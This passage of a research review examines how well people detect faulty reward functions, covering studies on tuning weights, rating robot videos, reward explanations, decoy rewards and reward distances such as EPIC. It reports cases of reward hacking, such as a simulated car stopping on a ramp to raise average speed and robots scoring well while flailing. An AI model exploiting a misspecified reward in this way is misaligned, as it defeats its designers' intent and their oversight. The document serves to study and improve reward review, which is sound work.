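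Performance after training is also an unstable standard for judging reward functions. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 Hungry-Thirsty rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one. Muslimani and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over three learning algorithms and a range of settings, though they kept the discount factor at 0.99.

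### Tuning eight weights

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a harder task and a real person's preferences in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. The task was Lunar Lander, in which an agent steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. Eleven practitioners had to set all eight of the reward's weights from scratch. One of the researchers acted as the expert, watching 148 pairs of video clips and picking the better landing in each without seeing any scores. The practitioners saw 15 of these pairs.

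Whenever participants changed a weight, the program showed them the new return of both clips in every pair, so they could check whether the reward agreed with the expert on each pair. Six participants also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and five did not. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward and counted how often the spacecraft came down with at least one leg on the pad.

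The average success rate was 63% for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it (p = 0.042), but individual results varied widely. Without the coefficient, four people's rewards never produced a successful landing, and the fifth person's did so 99% of the time. If one more person in that group had matched the 99% rate, the group's average would have doubled to about 40%. With the coefficient, three people reached at least 99%, and the others reached 60%, 17% and 0%. Participants changed the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

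A second reader could probably have caught some of the faults. One participant gave the agent 20 points for crashing, and two others rewarded it for moving away from the pad. None of these three reward functions led to a successful landing, and they had the three lowest coefficients, between 0.24 and 0.42.

Other faults are much harder to see. The following two rewards come from different participants:

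| Weight | Tuned without the coefficient | Tuned with the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Moving away from the pad | −1 | −1 |
| Gaining speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tilting further | −1 | −0.1 |
| Gaining leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Using the side engine, per step | −0.1 | 0 |
| Using the main engine, per step | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crashing | −10 | −10 |
| Landing safely | 10 | 10 |
| **Coefficient** | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| **Landing success** | 0% | 100% |

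Half of the weights are identical. If anything, the reward that failed looks more sensible, since it discourages waste and tilting, while the one that succeeded gives a small bonus for gaining speed. The penalty for using the engines may explain the failure. Firing both engines for 100 steps subtracts 20 points, as much as the difference between landing and crashing. This is easy to miss because the penalty is listed as a tenth of a point per engine per step, next to 10 points for landing. Muslimani and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, this participant made the same kind of mistake as P25, in a reward where it is harder to notice.

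The coefficient did not reveal the problem either. The failed reward scored 0.68, which means it agreed with the expert on roughly 84% of pairs, more than the successful reward did. Ranking existing clips can test a reward only on the behaviour in those clips, and an agent in training may learn behaviour that none of them show.

Muslimani and colleagues also used an algorithm to fit the eight weights directly to the expert's 148 preferences. The resulting rewards led to successful landings 70% of the time, about as often as the rewards from participants who had the coefficient. Once an expert has supplied preferences, there may be little reason to tune the weights by hand, though someone would still have to decide whether to trust the result.

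### Would a doctor or a pilot do better?

These experiments are a poor guide to how often a physician would miss a fault in an inferred reward. Their participants knew how agents use rewards, but many still failed to add the rewards up. A physician has probably had less practice at this and might do worse. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tests whether people without AI expertise can predict the behaviour that a given reward encodes.

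On the other hand, Hungry-Thirsty does not test an expert's knowledge of the subject, because its rules fit on a page and the four situations cover everything that matters. In the landing study by Chen and colleagues, an instructor pilot might have suspected that turbulence explained the low weight on a steady descent. Suspecting this would take knowledge of flying rather than skill at adding up rewards, and none of the three experiments measures that kind of knowledge.

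Inferred rewards are also likely to have different faults. P25's mistake would be unlikely to survive inverse reinforcement learning, because a reward that makes endless drinking optimal cannot explain a record of agents that walk to the food and eat. The algorithm has already compared the total rewards, at least for the situations in the record. It typically errs by mistaking a circumstance for a preference, or by assigning arbitrary values to states the expert never visited. It is unknown whether people find such errors easier to spot than P25's.

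The 53% in Booth and colleagues' experiment measures how often participants wrote faulty rewards, but people may recognise in someone else's work a mistake they would make themselves. Participants judged other people's rewards only in the experiment with pairs, where they had to choose one of the two. That experiment therefore cannot show how often they would have approved a faulty reward, or rejected a sound one, if they had seen it on its own.

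Still, reading the numbers often misled the participants, even though the rewards were simple and they had relevant training and full knowledge of the rules. This is reason enough not to rely much on an expert's approval of a list of weights. Instead of asking a courier whether 2 points per metre of grass is about right, organisers could ask whether it is worth going 14 m further to keep off 8 m of lawn. Nobody appears to have tested this change on reviewers of inferred rewards.

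## Do experts judge rewards better when shown behaviour or explanations?

A developer can show reviewers how an agent behaves after learning from the reward, or explain what the reward favours, instead of giving them a list of weights. Both methods can reveal faults that are hard to see in the weights alone. Nobody knows which helps experts more, because none of the studies below gave people a mixture of sound and faulty rewards and counted how many they sorted correctly with each method. Most measured something close to that, such as agreement with a benchmark or understanding of the reward. In the one experiment that compared showing behaviour with giving explanations, people who watched the behaviour often drew the wrong conclusion.

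### Rating recorded behaviour

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on how reliably people judge behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh compared systems that use a language model to write rewards for simulated robots. Such a system writes several rewards as code, trains an agent on each, and uses the results to revise the code. The researchers wanted to know whether robots with high benchmark scores were doing what their designers intended.

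Two of them therefore rated 257 video clips, each showing one attempt at a task. They gave one rating for completion (did the robot achieve the task?) and, for most clips, another for naturalness (did it do so in the way the rater expected?), both on five-point scales. The clips came in random order with a description of the task. The raters did not know which system had produced a clip, but they did know the purpose of the study. The benchmark had also scored each filmed attempt, so the researchers could compare its scores with the completion ratings:

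| Benchmark | Typical tasks | Clips | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Opening a drawer, pressing a button | 79 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | Hopping, swimming | 41 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | Feeding a patient, scratching an itch | 70 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) | 0.24 | 0.45 |
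| HumanoidBench | Walking, crawling | 67 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two lowest correlations seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark. The robot's arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. On HumanoidBench, the raters were much stricter. The benchmark rewards a humanoid robot for staying upright and moving forwards, but the raters did not accept the result as walking. So the raters probably missed failures on Assistax and caught a fault in the benchmark on HumanoidBench, though a low correlation alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

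Some faults can't be seen on video, even close up. One robot scored well on the standard reward for scratching an itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The researchers recommend giving automatic judges measurements of whatever the task depends on, such as speed when the task is to run fast, and human reviewers would need them just as much.

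The raters were consistent with themselves but agreed less with each other. When they unknowingly saw a clip again, they repeated their completion rating exactly in 84% of 19 comparisons and their naturalness rating in 62% of 16. Between raters, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.74 for completion on the 24 clips that both rated and 0.57 for naturalness on 17 clips. Much of the disagreement about completion came from how strictly each rater used the scale. They gave identical completion ratings only 42% of the time but ranked the clips similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The rank correlation for naturalness was only 0.54, so they also disagreed about which clips looked more natural.

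The two raters had no such trouble with the humanoid robots, many of which flailed wildly. They gave these robots the lowest possible naturalness rating 70 times out of 73, and marked all 73 ratings as high-confidence. They were highly confident in only 60% of their naturalness ratings on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax. So two people who had worked on the same project could agree on a glaring fault but not on a subtle one, and outside experts might well agree less.

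The researchers also tested an automatic judge, Claude Opus 5, which takes images as well as text. On a scale from 0 to 1, human completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the robot had done badly or well. The model did about as well as people on low-scoring clips and slightly better on middling ones, but its average error rose to about 0.42 on high-scoring clips. This weakness matters for reviewing rewards because an agent trained on a subtly wrong reward will usually do most things right. The model also scored clips in which the camera view hid the outcome. People who looked at these clips noticed the problem, and the researchers rendered the clips again.

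### What else shapes the behaviour

A reviewer who watches an agent sees the combined effect of the reward, the training and the setting. The same benchmark gives examples of how training can mislead a reviewer in either direction. Only four of 30 changes to the reward-writing systems clearly helped, and one of them was to judge each agent at the point in training when it earned the most of its own reward, instead of at the end. Two reviewers who watched the same agent, one at each point, would see different behaviour from the same reward and might judge it differently. A strong learning algorithm can also hide faults in a reward. The researchers chose a modest algorithm for Meta-World because a better one solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward.

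They also measured how far each system's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. Closeness to the benchmark's reward hardly predicted how well the trained agents did, with correlations of −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo. Some of the distant rewards may have been good alternatives. Even so, an agent's success is weak evidence that its reward resembles the one its designers had in mind.

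Nine of the 67 trained humanoid robots earned more than 75% of the standard reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To test whether the learning algorithm was responsible, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the trained robots, so the fault was in the reward. A reviewer could test an inferred reward in the same way, without training anything, by describing some plainly bad behaviour and asking the developer to compute its return.

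The setting is harder to deal with. The delivery robot's two pairs of surcharges (8 and 2, or 5 and 4) produce different trips only when roadworks close route C, so someone has to think of testing the robot with that route closed.

### Searching for settings where a reward fails

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had a program do that thinking. Their method starts from a reward that a designer has written and treats it only as evidence. The reward probably produces good behaviour in the settings the designer had in mind, but many other rewards would do so too. The program keeps a sample of these candidates. It then looks for a new setting M in which the designer's response would rule out as many of them as possible, by maximising

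I(M) = H(w | evidence so far) − E[H(w | evidence so far, response in M)]

Here w stands for the true weights, H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the program is about the weights, and E is the average over the responses the designer might give.

Suppose the program assigns equal probability to the delivery robot's two pairs of surcharges, which is one bit of uncertainty. While route C is open, both pairs lead to the same trip, so the designer's response doesn't show which pair is right and I(M) is 0. With route C closed, the pairs lead to different trips. The response of a designer who always corrects the wrong choice would then show which pair is right, so I(M) is 1 bit and the program proposes the street with roadworks.

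He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to move into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six weighted features, including speed and closeness to other vehicles. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution adjusted the weights over four rounds. The new driving settings came from this method, a random draw, or a difficulty ranking that rated settings as harder when the cars and cones were closer.

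When the settings came from the method, the experts' rewards caused the fewest violations of seven rules, which covered such things as collisions, speeding and leaving the road. The experts also watched the car drive in each new setting under the reward they had written before seeing that setting. They rated its behaviour worse in the settings from the method than in the difficult ones. Many of the difficult settings were crowded roads that earlier versions of the reward already handled, whereas one of the settings from the method was a nearly empty road on which the car crashed.

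Some of the settings that the experts rated worst broke none of the seven rules. In several, the car narrowly avoided hitting another vehicle. An automatic check would have passed these drives, so the experts caught problems that the rules missed. The car planned its path with a complete model of how it moved, without any training, which makes it more likely that the reward caused the bad driving.

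This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that experts can find faulty rewards by watching behaviour. It does not show how many faults the experts missed, because nobody knew the correct reward for their preferred driving. It also gives no false-alarm rate, and the experts knew they were judging their own work. For an inferred reward, the program could start from the many rewards that explain the recorded behaviour equally well and look for settings where those rewards favour different behaviour. He and Dragan did not try this, and it would take a simulator and a large stock of possible settings, of which their car had about 274,000.

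### Understanding a reward and judging it

A developer can also explain the reward. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) divides explanations into those about features and those about behaviour. Feature explanations show the weights on all the features, on only the most important ones, or on a few broader concepts that combine several features. Behaviour explanations show the best and worst trajectories, a selection of important moments, or a breakdown of what the agent expects to gain from each action.

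They also propose four ways to measure whether people have understood. Participants can describe in their own words how the robot decides, pick out and weight the features it uses, choose among several trajectories as the robot would, or demonstrate the best trajectory themselves. For the first two, the score is the number of features and pairwise rankings that appear in both the participant's answer and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either.

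The delivery robot has three features and three rankings: closeness to people above grass, closeness above distance, and grass above distance. A participant who names all the features but puts grass above closeness gets five of the six items right and adds a wrong one, for a score of 5/7, or 0.71. But a participant who believes the surcharges are 5 and 4 when they are really 8 and 2 gets a perfect 1, because the order of the features is the same. This measure would therefore miss the difference that sends the robot past the pedestrian, while asking whether the robot prefers route A or route B would detect it.

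All four measures compare a person's answers with the robot's reward, so someone can get a perfect score by understanding a terrible reward. The measures don't test whether the person can tell that the reward is wrong, which also requires comparing it with the reward the robot should have.

Sanneman and Shah's paper set out a plan for experiments, and *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports experiments along those lines. When rewards had more features, people understood them less well and found them more work. Showing the reward directly was effective for both simple and complicated rewards. Combining features into broader concepts was the next best approach, and it lowered the workload when the reward was complicated. These results don't necessarily conflict with the trouble that practitioners had in reading the four numbers of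 Hungry-Thirsty, because an explanation can work better than the alternatives and still leave people with mistaken expectations. The comparison also tested how well people understood rewards, not how well they found faults in them.

### An error that eight people noticed

One experiment contained a real flaw that nobody had planted. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked 124 people without training in AI to study an agent playing a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's estimates. A third saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both.

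Reward bars split the total that the agent expects to earn from an action into types:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected future reward for taking action a in situation s, and Q_c is the part that comes from rewards of type c, such as damage to an enemy fort. For the delivery robot, route A's bars would be −30 for distance and −16 for closeness to a person, and route B's would be −24 for distance and −16 for grass.

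This display adds up the rewards, a step that the practitioners in Hungry-Thirsty often skipped. For P25's flawed reward, separate bars for the four situations would clearly show that the walk back from the distant food cancels out the reward for the meal. Nobody seems to have tested reward bars for this purpose.

At the end, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe how the agent made decisions, then scored the descriptions. People who had seen both reward bars and maps scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Seeing reward bars, with or without maps, also made a significant difference (p = 0.012), while the effect of maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

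Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, pointed out that the agent oddly expected large penalties for harming its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. About half of the participants saw the bars, and roughly one in eight of those pointed this out. That fraction is not a hit rate, because nobody had asked them to look for errors.

Anderson and colleagues traced the oddity to the learning algorithm rather than the reward. The algorithm had made random moves during training and learned to predict more of them. Reward bars show what the agent predicts it will receive, which depends on its training as well as on the reward. If these eight people had been reviewing the reward, they would have been wrong to reject it.

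### Contrasting trajectories and testing single situations

Bars of this kind work only if the reward divides naturally into types, and many inferred rewards are neural networks that don't divide this way. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert (2024) explain such rewards by comparison. Their program takes part of a trajectory, constructs an alternative that starts in the same situation but continues with different actions, and shows both with their average rewards. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a reader can guess that the reward discourages swerving.

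Wehner and colleagues applied this to a reward inferred by inverse reinforcement learning in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. A neural network stood in for the human reader. After training on 800 pairs of trajectories, it predicted the reward of new ones with a correlation of at most 0.60. It learned most from pairs that differed widely in reward. Wehner and colleagues state that this does not prove the explanations would inform people, and few reviewers would study 800 pairs. The network also learned only to predict the inferred reward, not to judge whether that reward was right.

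Short comparisons can also hide faults in a reward. The trajectories from the best version of the program averaged fewer than three steps. Over three steps beside the food, P25's reward gives about 1 per step for eating and 0.3 for walking away when not thirsty, which looks sensible because the fault shows up only over the whole trip.

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, instead question the reward about one situation at a time. They imagine a self-driving car whose training data include people crossing the road with dogs, but never a dog on its own. These data fit both a reward for stopping only when a person is present and a reward for stopping for either people or dogs. A tester asks for an explanation of the reward in a familiar scene, a person with two dogs, and is shown how much each feature contributed. If the dogs contributed almost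 nothing, the tester can infer that the car might not stop for a stray dog, without having seen that scene. The tester can therefore look for the fault in a setting already on record, whereas He and Dragan's method requires creating a setting that reveals it.

If the explanation is wrong, the program draws another candidate reward and the tester says which of the two explanations is better. This worked very well in simulations. In the dog example, agents trained on the original data earned −4.19 on average, and agents whose reward had gone through the tests earned −2.01. The best possible score was −2.00.

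The form of the explanation mattered a lot. A saliency map shows how strongly a feature affects the reward but not in which direction. When the tester saw only these maps, agents in the dog example earned −15.6, far worse than with no explanations. The maps correctly marked dogs as important, but a reward for stopping and a reward for driving on would have produced the same map. With d weights, up to 2ᵈ combinations of signs remain possible, so the delivery robot's three weights would leave eight.

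Mahmud and colleagues assume that the tester always answers correctly, and they report no experiments with people. They show how much a perfect reviewer could achieve, but not whether real experts would spot the missing weight on dogs. When the reward is a simple weighted sum, reviewers also learn nothing from the test that they couldn't learn by reading the weights, because the explanation in every situation consists of those weights. The test would be more useful for a model like the Google Maps one, which has 360 million parameters.

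### Watching compared with being told

Only one of these studies directly compared behaviour with explanation. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table. They knew it should keep the mug upright, stay low over the table, and keep away from a laptop and people. The robot had inferred its reward from earlier demonstrations that neglected one of these four aims, and the participants had to correct it by guiding the arm through new demonstrations.

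Each participant did this under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it carried out the movement it rated best before asking. In the third, it named the aim it was unsure about, for example the distance to the laptop. The participants' task after watching was close to a reviewer's. They knew what good behaviour was, saw the result of a faulty inferred reward, and had to work out what was wrong with it.

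After watching the robot, participants often reported focusing on an aim other than the one it neglected. Their demonstrations helped no more than those given without guidance, and the robot's reward became slightly worse in both cases, by 0.016 and 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the robot named the neglected aim, the reward improved by 0.021.

That improvement depended partly on how the learning algorithm weighted the new demonstrations. When the robot had named an aim, the algorithm assumed that people were concentrating on that aim and weighted their demonstrations accordingly. Without this weighting, the reward got worse by 0.017 here too. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed to a statistically significant degree.

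The explanation was also always correct, because the researchers had chosen the neglected aim themselves. The experiment therefore shows that people have difficulty diagnosing a reward from one movement. It doesn't show that they can judge an explanation, because they might have followed the robot even if it had named the wrong aim. Even the correct explanation was ambiguous. Some participants took uncertainty about the distance to the laptop as a request to stay as far away as possible, while others showed a safe working distance and ended up closer than before.

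Participants' preferences did not show which display helped them. Five preferred watching the robot, five preferred the explanation and two preferred neither. One who preferred watching said that seeing the robot's path made its flaws easier to identify. An organiser who asked reviewers which display they found most useful could easily choose the wrong one.

In normal use, the robot would have to find the neglected aim itself. Merker and colleagues' method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If couriers always keep about the same distance from pedestrians, this is probably deliberate. If the distance varies widely, they may not care about it, or they may have been attending to something else. Organisers can't tell which from the recordings, but they can ask a courier, so they could use the same calculation to choose which weights to ask an expert about.

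### Choosing a display for each kind of fault

The best way to show experts a reward function depends on what might be wrong with it. The pairings of faults and displays below are partly inference, because no experiment has tested several displays on the same set of faults.

| Possible fault | Most promising display | What is known about people |
|---|---|---|
| Small rewards add up to the wrong behaviour | Whole trajectories with their returns, split by type | Practitioners chose better between two rewards when they saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient; splitting by type is untested for this |
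| Arbitrary values in unfamiliar situations | Behaviour in settings where candidate rewards disagree | He and Dragan's experts rated behaviour as worse in such settings |
| A preference is missing or attached to the wrong feature | Named features with the size and sign of their effect | Merker and colleagues' participants often misdiagnosed this from behaviour; nobody has tested whether they would reject a wrong explanation |
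| Harm that a video does not show | Clips with measurements such as force or speed | Two raters were too generous on Assistax without them |
| The task is done in a bizarre way | Clips alone | Two raters were almost unanimous about flailing robots, but agreed less about subtler cases |

The second and third rows matter most for inferred rewards because they cover the errors that inverse reinforcement learning typically makes. A courier who is told that the robot gives a large weight to avoiding grass might remember that the lawn was flooded that month. The same courier could easily overlook a strange value for a street that no courier has ever used, but would be more likely to object if they saw the robot drive down it.

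## How are decoy and perturbed reward functions made?

To make a decoy, the organisers of a review change something in a plausible reward and check that an agent following the changed reward would behave worse. They then measure how much worse, and adjust the decoy's appearance so that it doesn't stand out from the other rewards. Researchers have often altered rewards to test algorithms, and Muslimani and colleagues showed practitioners faulty rewards, but using decoys to test experts who review inferred rewards is still only a proposal.

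Software testers use much the same method. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes faulty programs made from correct solutions to programming problems. Each has one change from the original, such as a swapped comparison or a number that is off by one. The researchers kept a faulty program only if it failed at least one hidden test that the original passed, which left 7,358. In the held-out test set, they paired every faulty program with a correct one. This method is harder to apply to inferred rewards because they don't come with hidden tests.

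### Six alterations

Each alteration below starts from the delivery robot's weights (1 for distance, 2 for grass and 8 for closeness to people) and changes which route scores highest.

| Alteration | Example | Scores of A, B and C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −46, −40, −38 | C |
| Reversed sign | A metre on grass earns 2 points instead of costing 2 | −46, −8, −38 | B |
| Wrong trade-off | The surcharge near people falls from 8 to 3 | −36, −40, −38 | A |
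| Missing feature | Grass carries no surcharge | −46, −24, −38 | B |
| Proxy for the real goal | The robot pays for pedestrians' complaints instead of closeness, and nobody complains | −30, −40, −38 | A |
| Wrong discounting | Delivery earns 100 points, and rewards shrink by 1% per metre | 33 to 37, 42 to 45, 37 | B |
| Local error in a cost map | The map omits the surcharge at the bus stop where people stand on route A | −30, −40, −38 | A |

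The reversed sign is the easiest to notice. It is also worse than it looks from the three scores, because the robot now gains a point for every metre it drives on grass and could earn more by circling the lawn than by delivering the parcel. The wrong trade-off is much harder to see because every weight still has the right sign and the weights are in the right order. A reviewer has to add up the score for each route to find the fault.

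Discounting needs the most care. No discount factor between 0 and 1 changes the winner under the original reward, because route C's extra metres come at the end of the trip, where they count for least. Adding 100 points for delivery without discounting doesn't change the winner either. But the two changes together favour short trips. With a discount of 1% per metre, delivery is worth about 79 points on route B and 69 on route C, and B wins wherever the grass lies along it. The ranges in the table allow for different positions of the grass and the pedestrian.

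Gleave and colleagues deliberately put a local error in a reward function for a task where an agent has to steer around a wall to a goal. Their "Mirage" reward is identical to the correct one except near a single spot on the other side of the wall from the agent, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the correct reward.

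### Checking that the change matters

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a definition that can serve as the test. A reward R̂ is misspecified in a given environment if

J(π̂) < J(π*)

where π̂ is the best policy for R̂, π* is the best policy for the true reward, and J is the average return a policy earns under the true reward. For the robot, organisers find the best route under the altered reward and look up its score under the original one. Lowering the surcharge near people from 8 to 6 fails to make a decoy, because route C still wins.

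Plausible alterations often fail this check. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) designed nine misspecified rewards for four simulated tasks, and only five of the nine lowered the true reward.

| Task and true goal | Misspecified reward | Type | Lowered the true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
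| | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes |
| | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes |
| | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes |
| Epidemic policy: balance health, economy and politics | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
| | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes |
| Video game: score points, move smoothly | Penalises jerky movement too little | Misweighting | No |
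| | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No |
| Insulin dosing: low cost to the patient | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes |

A misweighted reward measures the right things but gets their importance wrong. An ontological error uses a different measure for the same idea, and a scope error applies a measure to too small an area or period.

The check can give different results for different agents, as it does for the traffic reward based on average speed. The agent controls a car that must merge onto a highway. Small neural networks learned to merge, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This left its passengers stuck but raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake. An organiser who trained only a small network would have judged this reward harmless. Likewise, the "no" for jerky movement in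 the video game seems to apply only to larger networks, since Pan and colleagues also found that longer training on that reward eventually lowered the true one. Computing the best policy exactly avoids the problem but is practical only for small tasks.

Training can also hide an error altogether. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that in policy gradient, a common family of training methods, errors hardly matter when they concern outputs that the agent is unlikely to try at the start or that the faulty reward scores low. Some errors even help, for instance by steering the agent away from mediocre outputs where it would otherwise get stuck. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, most known cases of agents exploiting a reward involve too much reward for something, not too little. Organisers will therefore probably have more success making a bad option look good than making it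 look worse. For example, removing the surcharge at the bus stop makes route A win, while doubling it changes nothing.

Lists of programming faults are another source of alterations, but many of these would make poor decoys. *muPRL* (2024) describes a tool that plants faults in reinforcement learning programs in 15 ways, derived from 48 types of real fault. Three of the 15 affect the reward, by changing the discount factor, making the reward sparser or changing its scale. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) adds random noise to the reward. Changing the scale can upset training, so it is useful for testing software, but neither it nor noise that averages out to zero changes the best policy.

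### Grading the severity

Regret measures how much an agent loses by following the wrong reward:

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂)

The robot with a surcharge of 3 near people takes route A, which is worth −46 under the original reward. The best route is worth −38, so the robot's regret is 8. If the grass surcharge falls to 1.5 instead, the robot takes route B, with a regret of 2.

Scaling the original weights would change these figures. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023), a review of how robotics researchers evaluate learned rewards, describes a common alternative, the ratio of the two scores. For route A this is 38/46, or 0.83. But shaping changes the ratio. The shaped scores of −18 and −26 give 0.69 for the same mistake. Dividing the regret by the gap between the best and worst available scores gives a figure that neither scaling nor shaping changes. On these three routes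 the gap is 8, so route A gets 1 and route B gets 0.25.

A reward distance compares two rewards directly, without working out a policy. The best known is EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which Gleave and colleagues introduced. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are situations drawn at random, A is a random action, and E is the average over them. The added terms cancel any potential-based shaping. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen collection of moves, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

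D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping have a distance of 0, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.7, because a correlation of 0 gives √½. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the distance from the benchmark's own reward was 0.65 for random rewards on one set of tasks and 0.74 on another, and mostly between 0.2 and 0.45 for rewards written by language models.

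The robot's reward depends only on the ground it moves onto, so converting it to standard form only subtracts a constant. The EPIC distance between two reward functions therefore depends only on the correlation between their added penalties. The EPIC distances below use the 92 metres of the three routes as the coverage distribution, including 8 metres on grass and 2 close to a person.

| Change to a surcharge | Regret with C open | Regret with C closed | EPIC distance |
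|---|---|---|---|
| Near people, 8 to −8 | 8 | 6 | 0.90 |
| Near people, 8 to 3 | 8 | 6 | 0.24 |
| Grass, 2 to 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.09 |
| Grass, 2 to 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Grass, 2 to 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The first two changes are equally harmful on these routes, but the reversed sign is much easier to notice and has a much larger distance. The last two changes have the same distance, but only the surcharge of 1.5 changes the robot's route.

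### Where the grades mislead

A small EPIC distance does offer some protection. Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K is larger when the coverage distribution neglects moves that the two best policies make. The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, the distance is multiplied by 1,600 even before K and ‖R‖ come in, so only tiny distances guarantee much. Nor does a large distance guarantee any regret. In a world where actions have no effect, all policies do equally well and no reward can cause harm.

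Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that organisers should care about the worst loss across all pairs of policies, not just the best policies. They show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on this loss. Their own family of distances gives both, but only for a particular environment whose dynamics are known. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains how to interpret one of these distances. A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank policies in nearly the same order, and 1 means nearly the opposite order. Almost all pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5.

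The choice of coverage can hide a decoy. When Gleave and colleagues sampled moves from a randomly moving agent, Mirage was only 0.017 from the correct reward. With an expert's moves the distance fell to 0.00005, because experts never go near the false goal. A reward learned from preferences was farther from the correct reward on both samples, at 0.069 and 0.100 respectively, even though agents trained on it performed almost perfectly. Mirage's distance was large, at 0.397, only when the sample mixed random and expert moves. For the delivery robot, coverage taken from couriers who always use route C would give no distance, because every metre of that route carries the same penalty under any of the rewards in the table.

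Broad coverage brings a different problem, because EPIC's standard form needs the reward for moves between arbitrary situations, including impossible ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable moves, of which an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400. The paper shows that EPIC becomes unreliable when most moves are missing from the sample. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for moves unlike those in its training data. Inferred rewards are especially prone to this error away from the expert's usual path.

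But regret measured in one setting may not carry over to another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora consider a robot whose user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one. They compare two estimates of the user's weights, one with 0.4 for shortness and 0.6 for smoothness, and the other with the reverse. Measured by angle, both are equally close to the true weights, scoring 0.98 where 1 is a perfect match. Their regrets are 0.08 and 0.52 on the way to one destination but 0.17 and 0 on the way to another, so the ranking reverses. The harm from the robot's grass surcharge also depends on the setting, since a surcharge of 1.5 does harm only while route C is open and one of 3 does harm only when it is closed.

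Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew random reward weights for three simulated robot tasks. The angle between weights had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.45 with the reward the robot earned, and the correlation was sometimes negative. Performance in one setting correlated strongly with performance in another for a robot serving drinks (0.80), but weakly for two driving tasks (0.44 and 0.48). Organisers who grade decoys by regret should therefore compute it in several settings and report which ones they used.

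### Harmless changes as controls

A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every decoy, so a review must also include sound rewards. Some of these should carry harmless changes, because if only the faulty rewards were altered, a reviewer could look for signs of tampering and never think about behaviour.

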